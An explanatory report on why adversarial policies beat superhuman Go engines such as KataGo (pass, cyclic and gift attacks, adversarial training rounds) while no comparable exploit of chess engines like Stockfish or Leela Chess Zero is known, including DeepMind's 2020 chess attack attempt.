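# Why adversarial policies beat superhuman Go engines while no comparable exploit of chess engines is known

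## The two games, their engines and what counts as an exploit

Go and chess are two-player board games without chance or hidden information, and computer programs have for years been stronger than any human at both. Since 2022, however, researchers have trained programs that win most of their games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, even though they play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. Such a program is called an adversarial policy. It learns only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim, through legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attack of this kind. No comparable exploit of a strong chess program is known, and nobody has settled why. The proposed explanations depend on details of the rules and of how the programs choose their moves.

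### Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is. If a group of fifty stones has one liberty left, the opponent can therefore capture it in a single move and swing the score by about a hundred points, because the owner loses the stones and the opponent gains the space.

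Whether a group can permanently avoid capture usually depends on its eyes, the empty points it encloses. A stone that the opponent plays into an eye has no liberties and is removed immediately, unless it fills the group's last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is safe because no single move can fill both. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture in the long run. Good players judge whether a group is alive or dead many moves before any capture. The rules also forbid a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board.

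A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi, usually between five and eight points and normally including a half point to prevent ties.

At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, have no such step, so every stone still on the board counts for its owner. Under these rules, a player who passes before capturing the dead stones can lose a game they would otherwise have won, and one of the attacks on KataGo worked this way.

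### The chess rules that matter here

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can parry. If the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate. A player may also claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times with the same side to move, or when each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

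Go forbids repeating a board position, but in chess a losing player can sometimes force a draw by checking the king until the position repeats. A Go player who loses a group can still win on points elsewhere, whereas checkmate ends a chess game whatever the rest of the board looks like.

### Evaluation and search

An engine is a program that plays a game such as Go or chess. Nearly all engines combine an evaluation, which scores a position, with a search through possible moves. The engine tries a move, then a reply, then an answer to that reply, and so on. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, because there are too many possible positions (about 10<sup>172</sup> in Go, by an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite). Instead, it stops partway, evaluates the position at the end of each line, and chooses its move from the results.

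Search can correct errors in the evaluation. If the evaluation misjudges a position but the refutation is three moves deeper, the search will usually find it. Errors do lasting damage when the refutation lies in lines the search does not explore, or deeper than it can reach.

KataGo's neural network has a policy part and a value part. The policy part gives every legal move a probability, called the prior, before any search takes place, and the value part estimates the result of the game. Both learn from self-play, as Wang and colleagues describe. The engine plays against itself using search, and the policy part learns to predict the outcome of the search while the value part learns to predict who won. The search in the next round of games then starts from better estimates. However, the network learns mainly about the kinds of positions that arise when it plays against itself. Timbers, Bard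 and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, a 2022 DeepMind conference paper, that a different opponent can take it outside that range through valid play.

KataGo, one of the three engines that matter most for the comparison, is an open-source Go engine. Volunteers contribute the computing time for its continuing training. It evaluates positions with the neural network just described and searches with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of moves, exploring promising ones more, and averages the evaluations it finds. A visit, the unit of search effort, is one pass of the search through a position. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network at the time of their attack played like a top-100 European player without search and, with 4,096 visits per move, far better than the best humans.

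The published attacks of 2022 and 2023 targeted KataGo networks that relied mostly on convolution, which combines information from neighboring points and passes it on layer by layer. KataGo has since adopted transformers, in which every point of the board can influence every other within a single layer. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official release to support them. The project has used transformers for self-play since late August.

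Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, uses much the same method for chess, combining MCTS with a network that has policy and value outputs and learns from self-play games. Its networks have been transformers since 2022, according to Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post*, which quotes the developers as rating their BT4 network nearly 300 Elo points above their best convolutional one when both play without search. (A 300-point lead on the Elo rating scale corresponds to an expected score of about 85 percent.) Leela Chess Zero's release notes for *lc0 v0.32.0* list several interchangeable search algorithms, with the classic one as the default. A newer one shares results between different move orders that reach the same position, as KataGo's search has done since 2022. The developers had not decided by April 2026 whether to make it the default, according to their message in Jung's *Lc0 Status Update* (2026).

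Stockfish is the strongest chess engine by most tournament results. It evaluates positions with a small, fast type of network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") and has no policy network. It uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot change the result. It differs from the other two engines most in speed. Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo took more than an hour to make ten million visits on high-end consumer hardware, which is fewer than 3,000 visits per second. The hardware is not comparable, and a visit is not the same as a Stockfish position, but these differences are far too small to account for the gap.

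*LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (Uski, 2026) gives a table from a computer-chess semifinal in January 2026. After 52 games, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) was last of the six engines listed, seven points behind Stockfish. The two engines are not fully independent, because Stockfish's developers trained the evaluation for version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. A systematic error in Leela's network could therefore, in principle, pass into Stockfish's evaluation, and Stockfish's very different search would have to catch it.

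### Exploitability and strength

Strength in the everyday sense is how well a player does against the opponents it actually meets. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains over the result that perfect play would give. To put this in a formula, score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Write $\pi_1$ for the way an engine plays when it moves first and $\pi_2$ for the way it plays when it moves second. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the average scores of the first and the second player, and let $b(\cdot)$ be the best response, the opponent that does best against a given way of playing. The game value $v^*$ is the first player's score when both sides play perfectly, so the second player's is $-v^*$. Then

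$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Exploitability}(\pi) &= \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2)-v^*\big)+\big(u_2(\pi_1,b(\pi_1))+v^*\big)\Big]\\
&= \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,b(\pi_1))\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The game value cancels out, which helps because nobody knows it for chess or full-board Go. Exploitability ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1 for a player that loses every game to its best opponent.

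This is a harsh measure. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the same paper, shows why by comparing a strong chess player that loses to a single, particularly clever line of play with one that always resigns. Anyone who plays chess would call the strong one better, yet both are maximally exploitable.

The measure is even cruder for an engine that always answers the same position with the same move, because the best opponent's result is then certain. Go with a half point of komi has no draws, so the formula gives 0 if no opponent can beat the engine when it has the theoretically winning color, and 1 otherwise. Chess also allows a value of ½. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, this is the value for an engine that can be beaten when it plays one color but not the other. Real engines vary their moves a little from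 game to game, so their values can fall between these steps, but this doesn't make the number much more informative.

Low exploitability does not guarantee large wins. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but only ties on average with someone who always picks rock. Timbers and colleagues found something similar in Leduc poker, a tiny card game that researchers use for testing, where a nearly perfect player took only about 30 percent of what it could have won from a weak opponent.

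An engine can be expected to have some losing line. In a finite game without chance, every position is a win for one side or a draw if both play perfectly. An imperfect engine will, in some position, make a move that turns a better result into a worse one, and an opponent who can reach that position and punish the move will benefit. Wang and colleagues assume that their victim has such weaknesses because perfect play is computationally infeasible in a game as complex as Go. In chess, however, a mistake may only turn a win into a draw, so an engine could be imperfect and still never lose. Nobody has shown that any chess engine is like this.

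A useful way to judge an engine's exploitability is by how hard it is to find a losing line. Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring this by how much training an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues track both the attacker's win rate and the computing power it uses in training and during play. They suggest that finding an exploit should take a lot of computing power, because self-play will tend to have already found the easy exploits and immunized the engine against them. Their main attack still needed only about 14 percent of the computing power used to train its victim.

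Nobody can compute the exact best response in a game of this size. The calculation was feasible for one variant of poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, but Go has around 10<sup>170</sup>. Researchers instead compute an approximate best response by holding the engine fixed, training a new player against it, and recording how well that player does. Timbers and colleagues explain that the result is a lower bound on the engine's exploitability. Suppose an adversary plays 100 games, half with each color, and wins 95 with no draws. Its average score is (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9, so the engine's exploitability is at least about 0.9, allowing for luck in the sample. If the new player fails to win, the engine may still be highly exploitable, because a different attacker or a larger budget might succeed. Failed attacks on chess engines therefore don't prove that those engines are sound.

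### Who may do what, and when a win counts

Wang and colleagues define a threat model, or a description of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker plays one side and must win by legal moves. The victim's network does not learn between games, as is normal for an engine that people download and run. The attacker has gray-box access, which means it can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot see the weights, the numbers that determine that output.

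The restriction to legal moves excludes attacks such as that of Lan and colleagues, who at about the same time made KataGo, running at fewer than 50 visits per move, play poorly by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could win more easily by making the opponent resign.

Gray-box access is realistic for all three engines, because anyone can run a copy of them. It is more useful against KataGo and Lc0, whose policy networks let an attacker forecast the victim's next move with little compute. To learn Stockfish's reply, an attacker has to run its search. For slow opponents like this, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the opponent and consulting that instead.

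Beating the victim is not enough to count as an exploit, because a more efficient training method might produce a player that is simply better than KataGo, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack. They look for non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Their baseline was a human amateur. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs against Stockfish 18 as it loses (a pair is two games from the same opening with colors reversed). By this test, it is simply the stronger engine unless some third player beats version 19 while losing to version 18.

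Elo ratings are poor at revealing cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each player gets a single number that averages over them. According to KataGo's site, its rating games use a variety of networks to avoid these rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of these networks are KataGo's own, so they don't include a different kind of adversary.

Circles also seemed unlikely at the top on theoretical grounds, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against relying on this. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since their adversary is a weak player by any ordinary standard and the 2020 argument concerned comparisons between strong ones. Either way, a defender cannot assume that an engine is safe because it has beaten every strong opponent,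 since it may still lose to a weak one it has never played.

The test can miss exploits. An adversary that was as good as its victim at normal Go and also knew the trick would not lose to weaker baselines, even though it might win most of its games by the trick. A circle of the kind described is therefore good evidence of an exploit, but its absence is only weak evidence against one.

### Four conditions

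An attack on a strong engine works only if four conditions hold at once. This four-part division is original to this report, and later sections cover the conditions one by one.

1. The engine misjudges a class of positions. Such a class is a blind spot; in Go the best-known one consists of positions with cyclic groups, connected groups of stones that form a closed loop. A single misjudged position can also cost a game, but an attacker can reach a whole class by many routes, and a human can learn to recognize it.

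2. The attacker can steer the game there. The engine chooses half of the moves, so a misjudged position that arises only with its cooperation is of no use unless the engine's own preferences supply that cooperation.

3. The error survives the engine's search until it is too late. If the search uncovers the truth while there is still time to rescue the group or the king, the engine loses some ground and plays on.

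4. The error is large enough to decide the game. In Go it has to outweigh all the points that the attacker gave away in setting the trap. In chess it has to carry the attacker past the draw, and an engine that takes an equal position for a winning one, and then merely draws it, has not lost.

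## How adversarial policies beat Go engines

### Training against a frozen victim

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries in almost the same way. The main difference was that the adversary played against a copy of KataGo whose network never changed, a method they call victim-play. The adversary trained only on positions in which it had the move, because its task was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation. Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

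The adversary chooses its moves by tree search, as KataGo does. An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the engine itself would. This works in self-play, but here the adversary would end up preparing for sensible replies in positions where KataGo is about to blunder. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that it takes the opponent's moves from KataGo's own policy network, and they call the result adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. Whenever the search reaches a position with KataGo to move, it draws a reply at random according to KataGo's prior. In a position $x$ with the adversary to move, it follows the standard rule and goes to the move $c$ with the highest value of

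$$
\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(x)[c]\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.
$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has found after move $c$, $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the prior the adversary's own network gives to $c$, and $S$ counts the positions explored from a given point onward. Both $\bar V$ and $S$ leave out positions with KataGo to move, unless the game is over. The first term favors moves that have looked good so far. The second favors moves with a high prior but few visits, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. After 600 visits the adversary picks a move, strongly favoring those it explored most.

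Suppose a trap wins (value 1) if KataGo makes a natural-looking reply and loses (value −1) if KataGo finds the only refutation, and KataGo's policy network gives the natural reply a prior of 0.9. An ordinary search looks for KataGo's best reply, so visits concentrate on the refutation and the trap's average value falls toward −1. In the adversarial search, nine in ten visits follow the natural reply, so the trap's average value stays at about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

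This models KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search, because search makes it play better than its prior. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses per move. The full-search version helped an early adversary but didn't improve their final one against victims with up to 128 visits. Beyond that it took too much computation to test properly, although they saw signs that it would help. The success of the simpler model suggests that KataGo's search often settled on the same mistakes that its prior already favored.

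The adversary's network starts from random weights, both because gray-box access doesn't let an attacker copy KataGo's weights and because Wang and colleagues thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of simply becoming a better Go player. A random network loses almost every game against a strong engine, and it can learn little from constant losses about which moves were good. KataGo's training method addresses this by training the network to predict auxiliary targets besides the result, including the opponent's next move and which player ends up owning each point of the board. The network can then learn from a lost game, because the game still shows which stones survived and which areas the adversary kept.

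The last part of the method is a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, and Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a series of them. In their main attack, the first victim was an early network with only six blocks, playing without search. When the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later network, and after ten networks it faced the strongest one available in 2022. They then gave that network 2 visits per move and repeatedly doubled the number up to 131,072, this time requiring a 75 percent win rate before each increase.

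### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. After 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor), it won 99.9 percent of its games against the strongest network. Its training took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train that network.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo is far ahead by any human count and passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colors belongs to nobody, so KataGo gets no points for the empty areas that the scattered stones touch, while the adversary's corner counts in full. The rules in these games were slightly more lenient than the standard version because they removed dead stones from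 areas that KataGo had made completely safe, but KataGo passed before it had done this.

Some people suspected that KataGo lost only because it was following human custom, under which it would have won. Wang and colleagues reject this because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and its network receives the scoring rules as an input. KataGo's developer told them that between a few percent and 20 percent of its training games used these rules, so KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on. Even a little search made KataGo less vulnerable, however. When it used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, or to 88 percent if the adversary used a more computationally intensive search that simulates KataGo's own.

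Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a simple change to KataGo's code, which prevented the engine from passing until its only legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory. This is territory surrounded by groups that the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They describe the patched engine as about as strong as the original, although it won only 917 of 2,000 games against it, a small deficit that is unlikely to be due to chance.

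The patch also created a new weakness. In some positions, known as seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever moves there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, which the patched engine is not allowed to do. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions and beat the patched engine with them, but it lost to the unpatched one.

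### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then reran their procedure from the beginning against the patched engine, and the new adversary found a much deeper weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a closed loop of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop from the outside.

To survive, the loop needs what any other group needs: two eyes, a connection to a living group, or the capture of some of the stones surrounding it. KataGo has many chances to do one of these things but plays elsewhere. Meanwhile, the adversary fills the loop's liberties one by one, then captures the whole loop at once. For most of a typical game, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were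 less confident and changed more slowly.

The best version of this adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched engine playing without search. With 4,096 visits per move, the engine is far beyond human strength, but the adversary still won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the patched version and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. The patch is therefore not the source of the weakness.

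KataGo's losses fell only slowly as it searched more. The adversary won 82 percent of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72 percent when it used ten million. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the true rates could be about a dozen points higher or lower. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues spread the longest searches over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes an engine somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits in sequence. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more search did not help it, so it seems to rely more on a learned pattern than on calculation.

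Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. Their KataGo figure was a lower bound, so the true share is smaller. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a higher estimate for KataGo and puts the share at 10 percent. After 750 GPU-days the adversary was already winning 65 percent of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it was winning 94 percent. It needed about a million games in all, while KataGo had played more than 56 million. The adversary's share of the computation was much larger than its share of the games because KataGo searched deeply in the late stages of the curriculum, and that search counted toward the adversary's training computation.

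Human amateurs still beat this adversary, including novices who played it during the month it was open to anyone on KGS, an online Go server. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple strategies by hand for comparison. None worked well against the patched KataGo, so beating the engine takes more than bad or unusual play.

### Other engines and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such engines. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's policy network to predict the opponent's replies and so kept predicting the wrong moves.

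The attack did not transfer to every earlier KataGo network. The fully trained adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against the very early network it had first trained against. Wang and colleagues concluded that networks from different stages of training have their own weaknesses.

A human transferred the attack to other engines far more successfully than the program did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack unaided. On KGS, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of the games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits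 per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo and Sai, and against the closed-source engines Golaxy and FineArt.

The human results are the better evidence that the engines share a weakness. A program could win by memorizing sequences that happen to confuse one network, but a person who beats several engines with the same idea must have understood something general about them. The results also show that an attacker can prepare an attack on a closed engine by practicing on an open-source one. Pelrine still needed the program to discover the idea. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it daily, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

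### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, responded within weeks. From mid-December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that players had found online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This is a mild form of adversarial training, which trains a system on examples of attacks against it.

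It worked well against the attack it targeted. The original adversary's results declined steadily, and it won none of 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different loop. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against two later networks. Wu had added positions from their first new attacks to the training in February 2024, before the second of these networks appeared. All the adversaries in the table below won by capturing loops. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. The training compute listed for each attack includes that of the earlier adversaries it built on.

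| KataGo network | Adversary's wins, KataGo at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, KataGo with more search | Adversary's training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before training on loops | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 3,671 |

Each adversary had a different amount and kind of training, so the rising win rates in the lower rows don't mean that KataGo became easier to beat. The compute used is more informative. The attack on the May 2024 network started from the May 2023 adversary and took only about 290 further GPU-days. Counting from the original adversary, the total was about 8 percent of the compute that KataGo's training had used since the loop positions were added. But none of the later adversaries matched the original's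 97 percent win rate, and Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo's training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

The loops in these attacks differ in ways that a human player would hardly notice, and the defense is much the same each time. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network built a larger, oblong loop, and other adversaries varied the stones inside the loop. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on but still lost to close variants, so it had apparently not learned the general idea.

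### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues looked for other kinds of weakness in KataGo by training a very early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use loops, against the December 2023 network. The training produced what they call the gift attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, shows how the attack unfolds with the adversary playing Black.

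Black sets up a place where White, played by KataGo, can add a stone to one that Black can already capture. White needlessly plays there, and Black captures both stones with a single stone. White cannot capture that stone in return, because doing so would restore the board to what it was before White added the second stone, and the rule against repeating a position forbids this. Black keeps the key point, and a large black group that had been dead comes back to life.

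KataGo should have been able to avoid this. It had trained under the repetition rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have helped White even if the recapture had been legal. The adversary won 91 percent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits per move, well above the 64 visits at which they judge KataGo to be superhuman. Training it took 6 percent as much compute as training KataGo. It held up less well against deeper search than the loop attacks did.

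The gift attack does not involve loops, so KataGo has at least two separate blind spots that decide games, or three counting its early passing. This matters for the comparison with chess because an explanation of why Go engines are vulnerable has to cover more than one kind of position. The loop is still by far the most persistent blind spot. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were versions of it, including some by adversaries that did not yet use it when they started.

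### Repeated rounds of attack and defense

Wu had spent only a tiny share of KataGo's training on defense, because he also wanted to keep the engine strong in normal games. Tseng and colleagues devoted a much larger share to it. They trained the 2022 network until it reliably beat the original adversary, then trained the adversary until it beat the improved network, and alternated in this way for nine rounds. During each defensive phase, the engine played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

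In every round the defender learned to beat the adversary it was facing. With 256 visits per move it soon won more than 95 percent of the games, though it rarely reached 100 percent, even against an opponent that played terribly. The improved engines also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, trained against the final engine, still won 59 percent of its games against that engine at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training that adversary and its predecessors took 26 percent as much compute as training the engine.

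An outside attack took less compute. Tseng and colleagues trained the same early adversary that had led to the gift attack against the final engine, without letting it see any of the engines in between. After about 1,400 GPU-days, or 5 percent of the compute used to train the engine, it won 81 percent of its games against the engine at 512 visits per move. The attack again used a loop, this time built with a trick that Tseng and colleagues describe in the first version of their paper.

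The adversary steers the engine into making a loop that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a secure connection because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. When the loop is almost out of liberties, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. The engine protects the joint, as it would in a normal game, and the adversary captures the entire loop on the next move. The engine could have saved the loop by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

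This attack won only 4 percent of games when the engine searched more, at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had carried over to deeper search much more quickly against the unprotected network, so the nine rounds made the engine harder to exploit. They also made it weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network it started from won 66 percent of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

The experiment also shows that a failed attack does not mean an engine is safe. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the engine it was attacking, so those three engines could have seemed robust. The adversary from the last round later beat all of them, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that the three engines were no safer than the others.

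They also tested whether engines were human-robust, meaning that an engine never loses a game in which a competent human, taking over its moves at the right moment, would reliably have done substantially better. None of the engines they tested met this standard, since amateurs can defend against the attacks practically every time. Pelrine also carried out several of the attacks by hand, and in March 2024 beat the December 2023 network in a game where the engine played without search.

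Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues therefore think an engine could perhaps become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks and someone found a faster way to produce them.

### A transformer engine

The engines that had lost to the cyclic attack all used convolutional networks, although for the closed-source ones this is only probable. Wu had suggested that such networks learn to judge whether a group is alive from local information, by a method that fails on larger groups. If this was the cause, a network that can relate distant points directly might be immune. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. The engine learned only from games against itself, so it could not inherit the misjudgment from a convolutional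 engine's games.

The engine was weaker than KataGo. Its training took 563 GPU-days, and the team estimates that it needed 32,768 visits per move to reach the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professional players. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits, about as often as it had beaten ELF OpenGo. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops. This further training took less compute than training the engine, but the adversary's total training, including the original run, took more than four times as much.

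This rules out convolution as the sole cause, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer engine might be less vulnerable. Another team's engine, which combines convolution with a transformer, was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a purely convolutional engine of similar size, but it still misjudged some. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, in which an engine faces only an opponent that reasons exactly as it does, and has little incentive to explore unusual positions. Leela Chess Zero also trains through self-play, so if they are right, chess engines of this type may have blind spots too.

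### The position in 2026

The most recent KataGo network with published attack results is from May 2024. It lost 56 percent of its games against the cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. According to KataGo's training site, the project adopted a very large new network trained by outside contributors in April 2026, and its strongest network in September was a transformer. Cyclic groups do not appear in the site's news entries up to September 15, 2026, and no test of the new transformers against any of the attacks appears to have been published.

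There are some reasons to expect improvement. Going by the data counts in the names of KataGo's networks, the training data grew by about 1.3 billion positions between the last network before the loop training and the May 2024 network, and by another 2.2 billion up to September 2026. If Wu has continued to include cyclic positions, the current networks have trained on far more of them. They are also much stronger transformers than the one Tseng and colleagues built, and so closer to the deeper network that team thought might escape the problem.

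Each earlier KataGo network trained to resist attacks held up against the ones it had trained on, then lost to a modified loop, sometimes after the adversary had trained for a few hundred more GPU-days. The attackers also benefited from playing engines that did not learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the engine while the attacker is still looking for an exploit, but they did not test this. Nobody has yet attacked the 2026 networks. They are probably harder to beat with loops than the 2022 networks, but an adversary trained specifically against them could probably still win.

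## What has been tried against chess engines

There is only one known published experiment in which researchers trained an attacker of this kind against a chess program. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind ran it in 2020, two years before the attacks on KataGo, to test their method of estimating exploitability. The attacker beat an early version of the program but failed against all the later ones.

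### The chess experiment

Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against an AlphaZero-style agent that had learned chess from self-play. They used fixed copies of its network saved at different points in training, which is counted in steps, each an update on one batch of positions. The attacker beat the copy saved after 50,000 steps but not the one saved after 100,000 steps or any later copy, and three runs gave the same result. The paper's main text puts the agent's full training at 400,000 steps and an appendix puts it at 550,000, but by either figure the attacker was already failing a quarter of the way through.

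The method, which resembles the one later used on KataGo, also works in games with hidden information, so Timbers and colleagues could check it on games small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response. In seven such games, against decent but imperfect opponents, the attacker achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of the best response's value. The failure in chess is therefore unlikely to be due to a basic flaw in the method.

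The attacker got only 90 percent of the maximum score in chess even against an opponent that picked its moves at random, compared with 100 percent in Go and Connect Four, because about one chess game in ten ended in a draw. A human beginner who has learned the basic checkmates would beat a random mover nearly every time. The attacker was evidently poor at finishing won games, and a stronger victim could only make that harder.

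The victim was also weak. With search, it beat Stockfish at level 5 and nothing stronger. Stockfish's skill setting runs from 0 to 20 and makes the engine play worse on purpose, so level 5 is far below its full strength. At full strength, Stockfish would almost certainly have won most of its games against this agent, so there was almost certainly a winning strategy that the attack did not find. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how robust even this agent was.

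The one success is also hard to interpret. An agent with 50,000 steps of training was presumably weaker still, and the attacker may have just played better chess. That would not be an exploit like the one against KataGo, where the adversary loses to amateurs.

### Too few wins to learn from

Timbers and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to a lack of wins for the attacker to learn from. They had also used little compute, with 64 of Google's TPU chips playing games and 4 training the network for one day, and they had not tuned the method for chess.

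The training rule shows why an attacker that always loses gets stuck. In the version of the method that Timbers and colleagues published in 2022, which follows AlphaZero, the network learns by reducing

$$
L=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \rho(a)\log p(a)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), $v$ is the result the network predicted, $p(a)$ is the prior it gave to move $a$, and $\rho(a)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and $c$ sets its strength.

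If the attacker loses every game, the result $z$ is always −1, and the network soon predicts −1 for every position. The search then values all moves equally and distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the prior $p$, so the search's move distribution $\rho$ comes out close to $p$. The middle term of the training loss is lowest when $p$ equals $\rho$, so training barely changes the policy and the attacker keeps playing much as it did before. A few wins are enough to restart learning, because the positions leading to them get a higher value and the search begins to prefer them.

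Draws would also break it, since a draw scores 0 and a loss scores −1. But the attacker would then learn to draw, and might never find a win from there.

### The same method in Go

The method did much better in Go. The 2020 text describes an attacker that took advantage of how the game is scored, which sounds closer to the later pass attack on KataGo than to the cyclic attack. In the 2022 version, Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go agents they had trained at nearly the scale of the original AlphaZero, with 4,000 TPUs generating the self-play games. One agent's value network was trained on the final result of each game, and the other's on the agent's own estimates 25 steps later. Both agents used 800 simulations (also called visits) per move.

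At first the attacker won roughly 20 percent of its games against the first agent and 40 percent against the second. The second agent was much stronger at Go and won 76.75 percent of their games against each other. A developer who chose between the two based on those games would therefore have picked the one that was easier to exploit, at least for this attacker.

Timbers and colleagues then added a curriculum. They first trained the attacker against an agent limited to 1 simulation per move, then continued training its network as they raised the limit to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90 percent.

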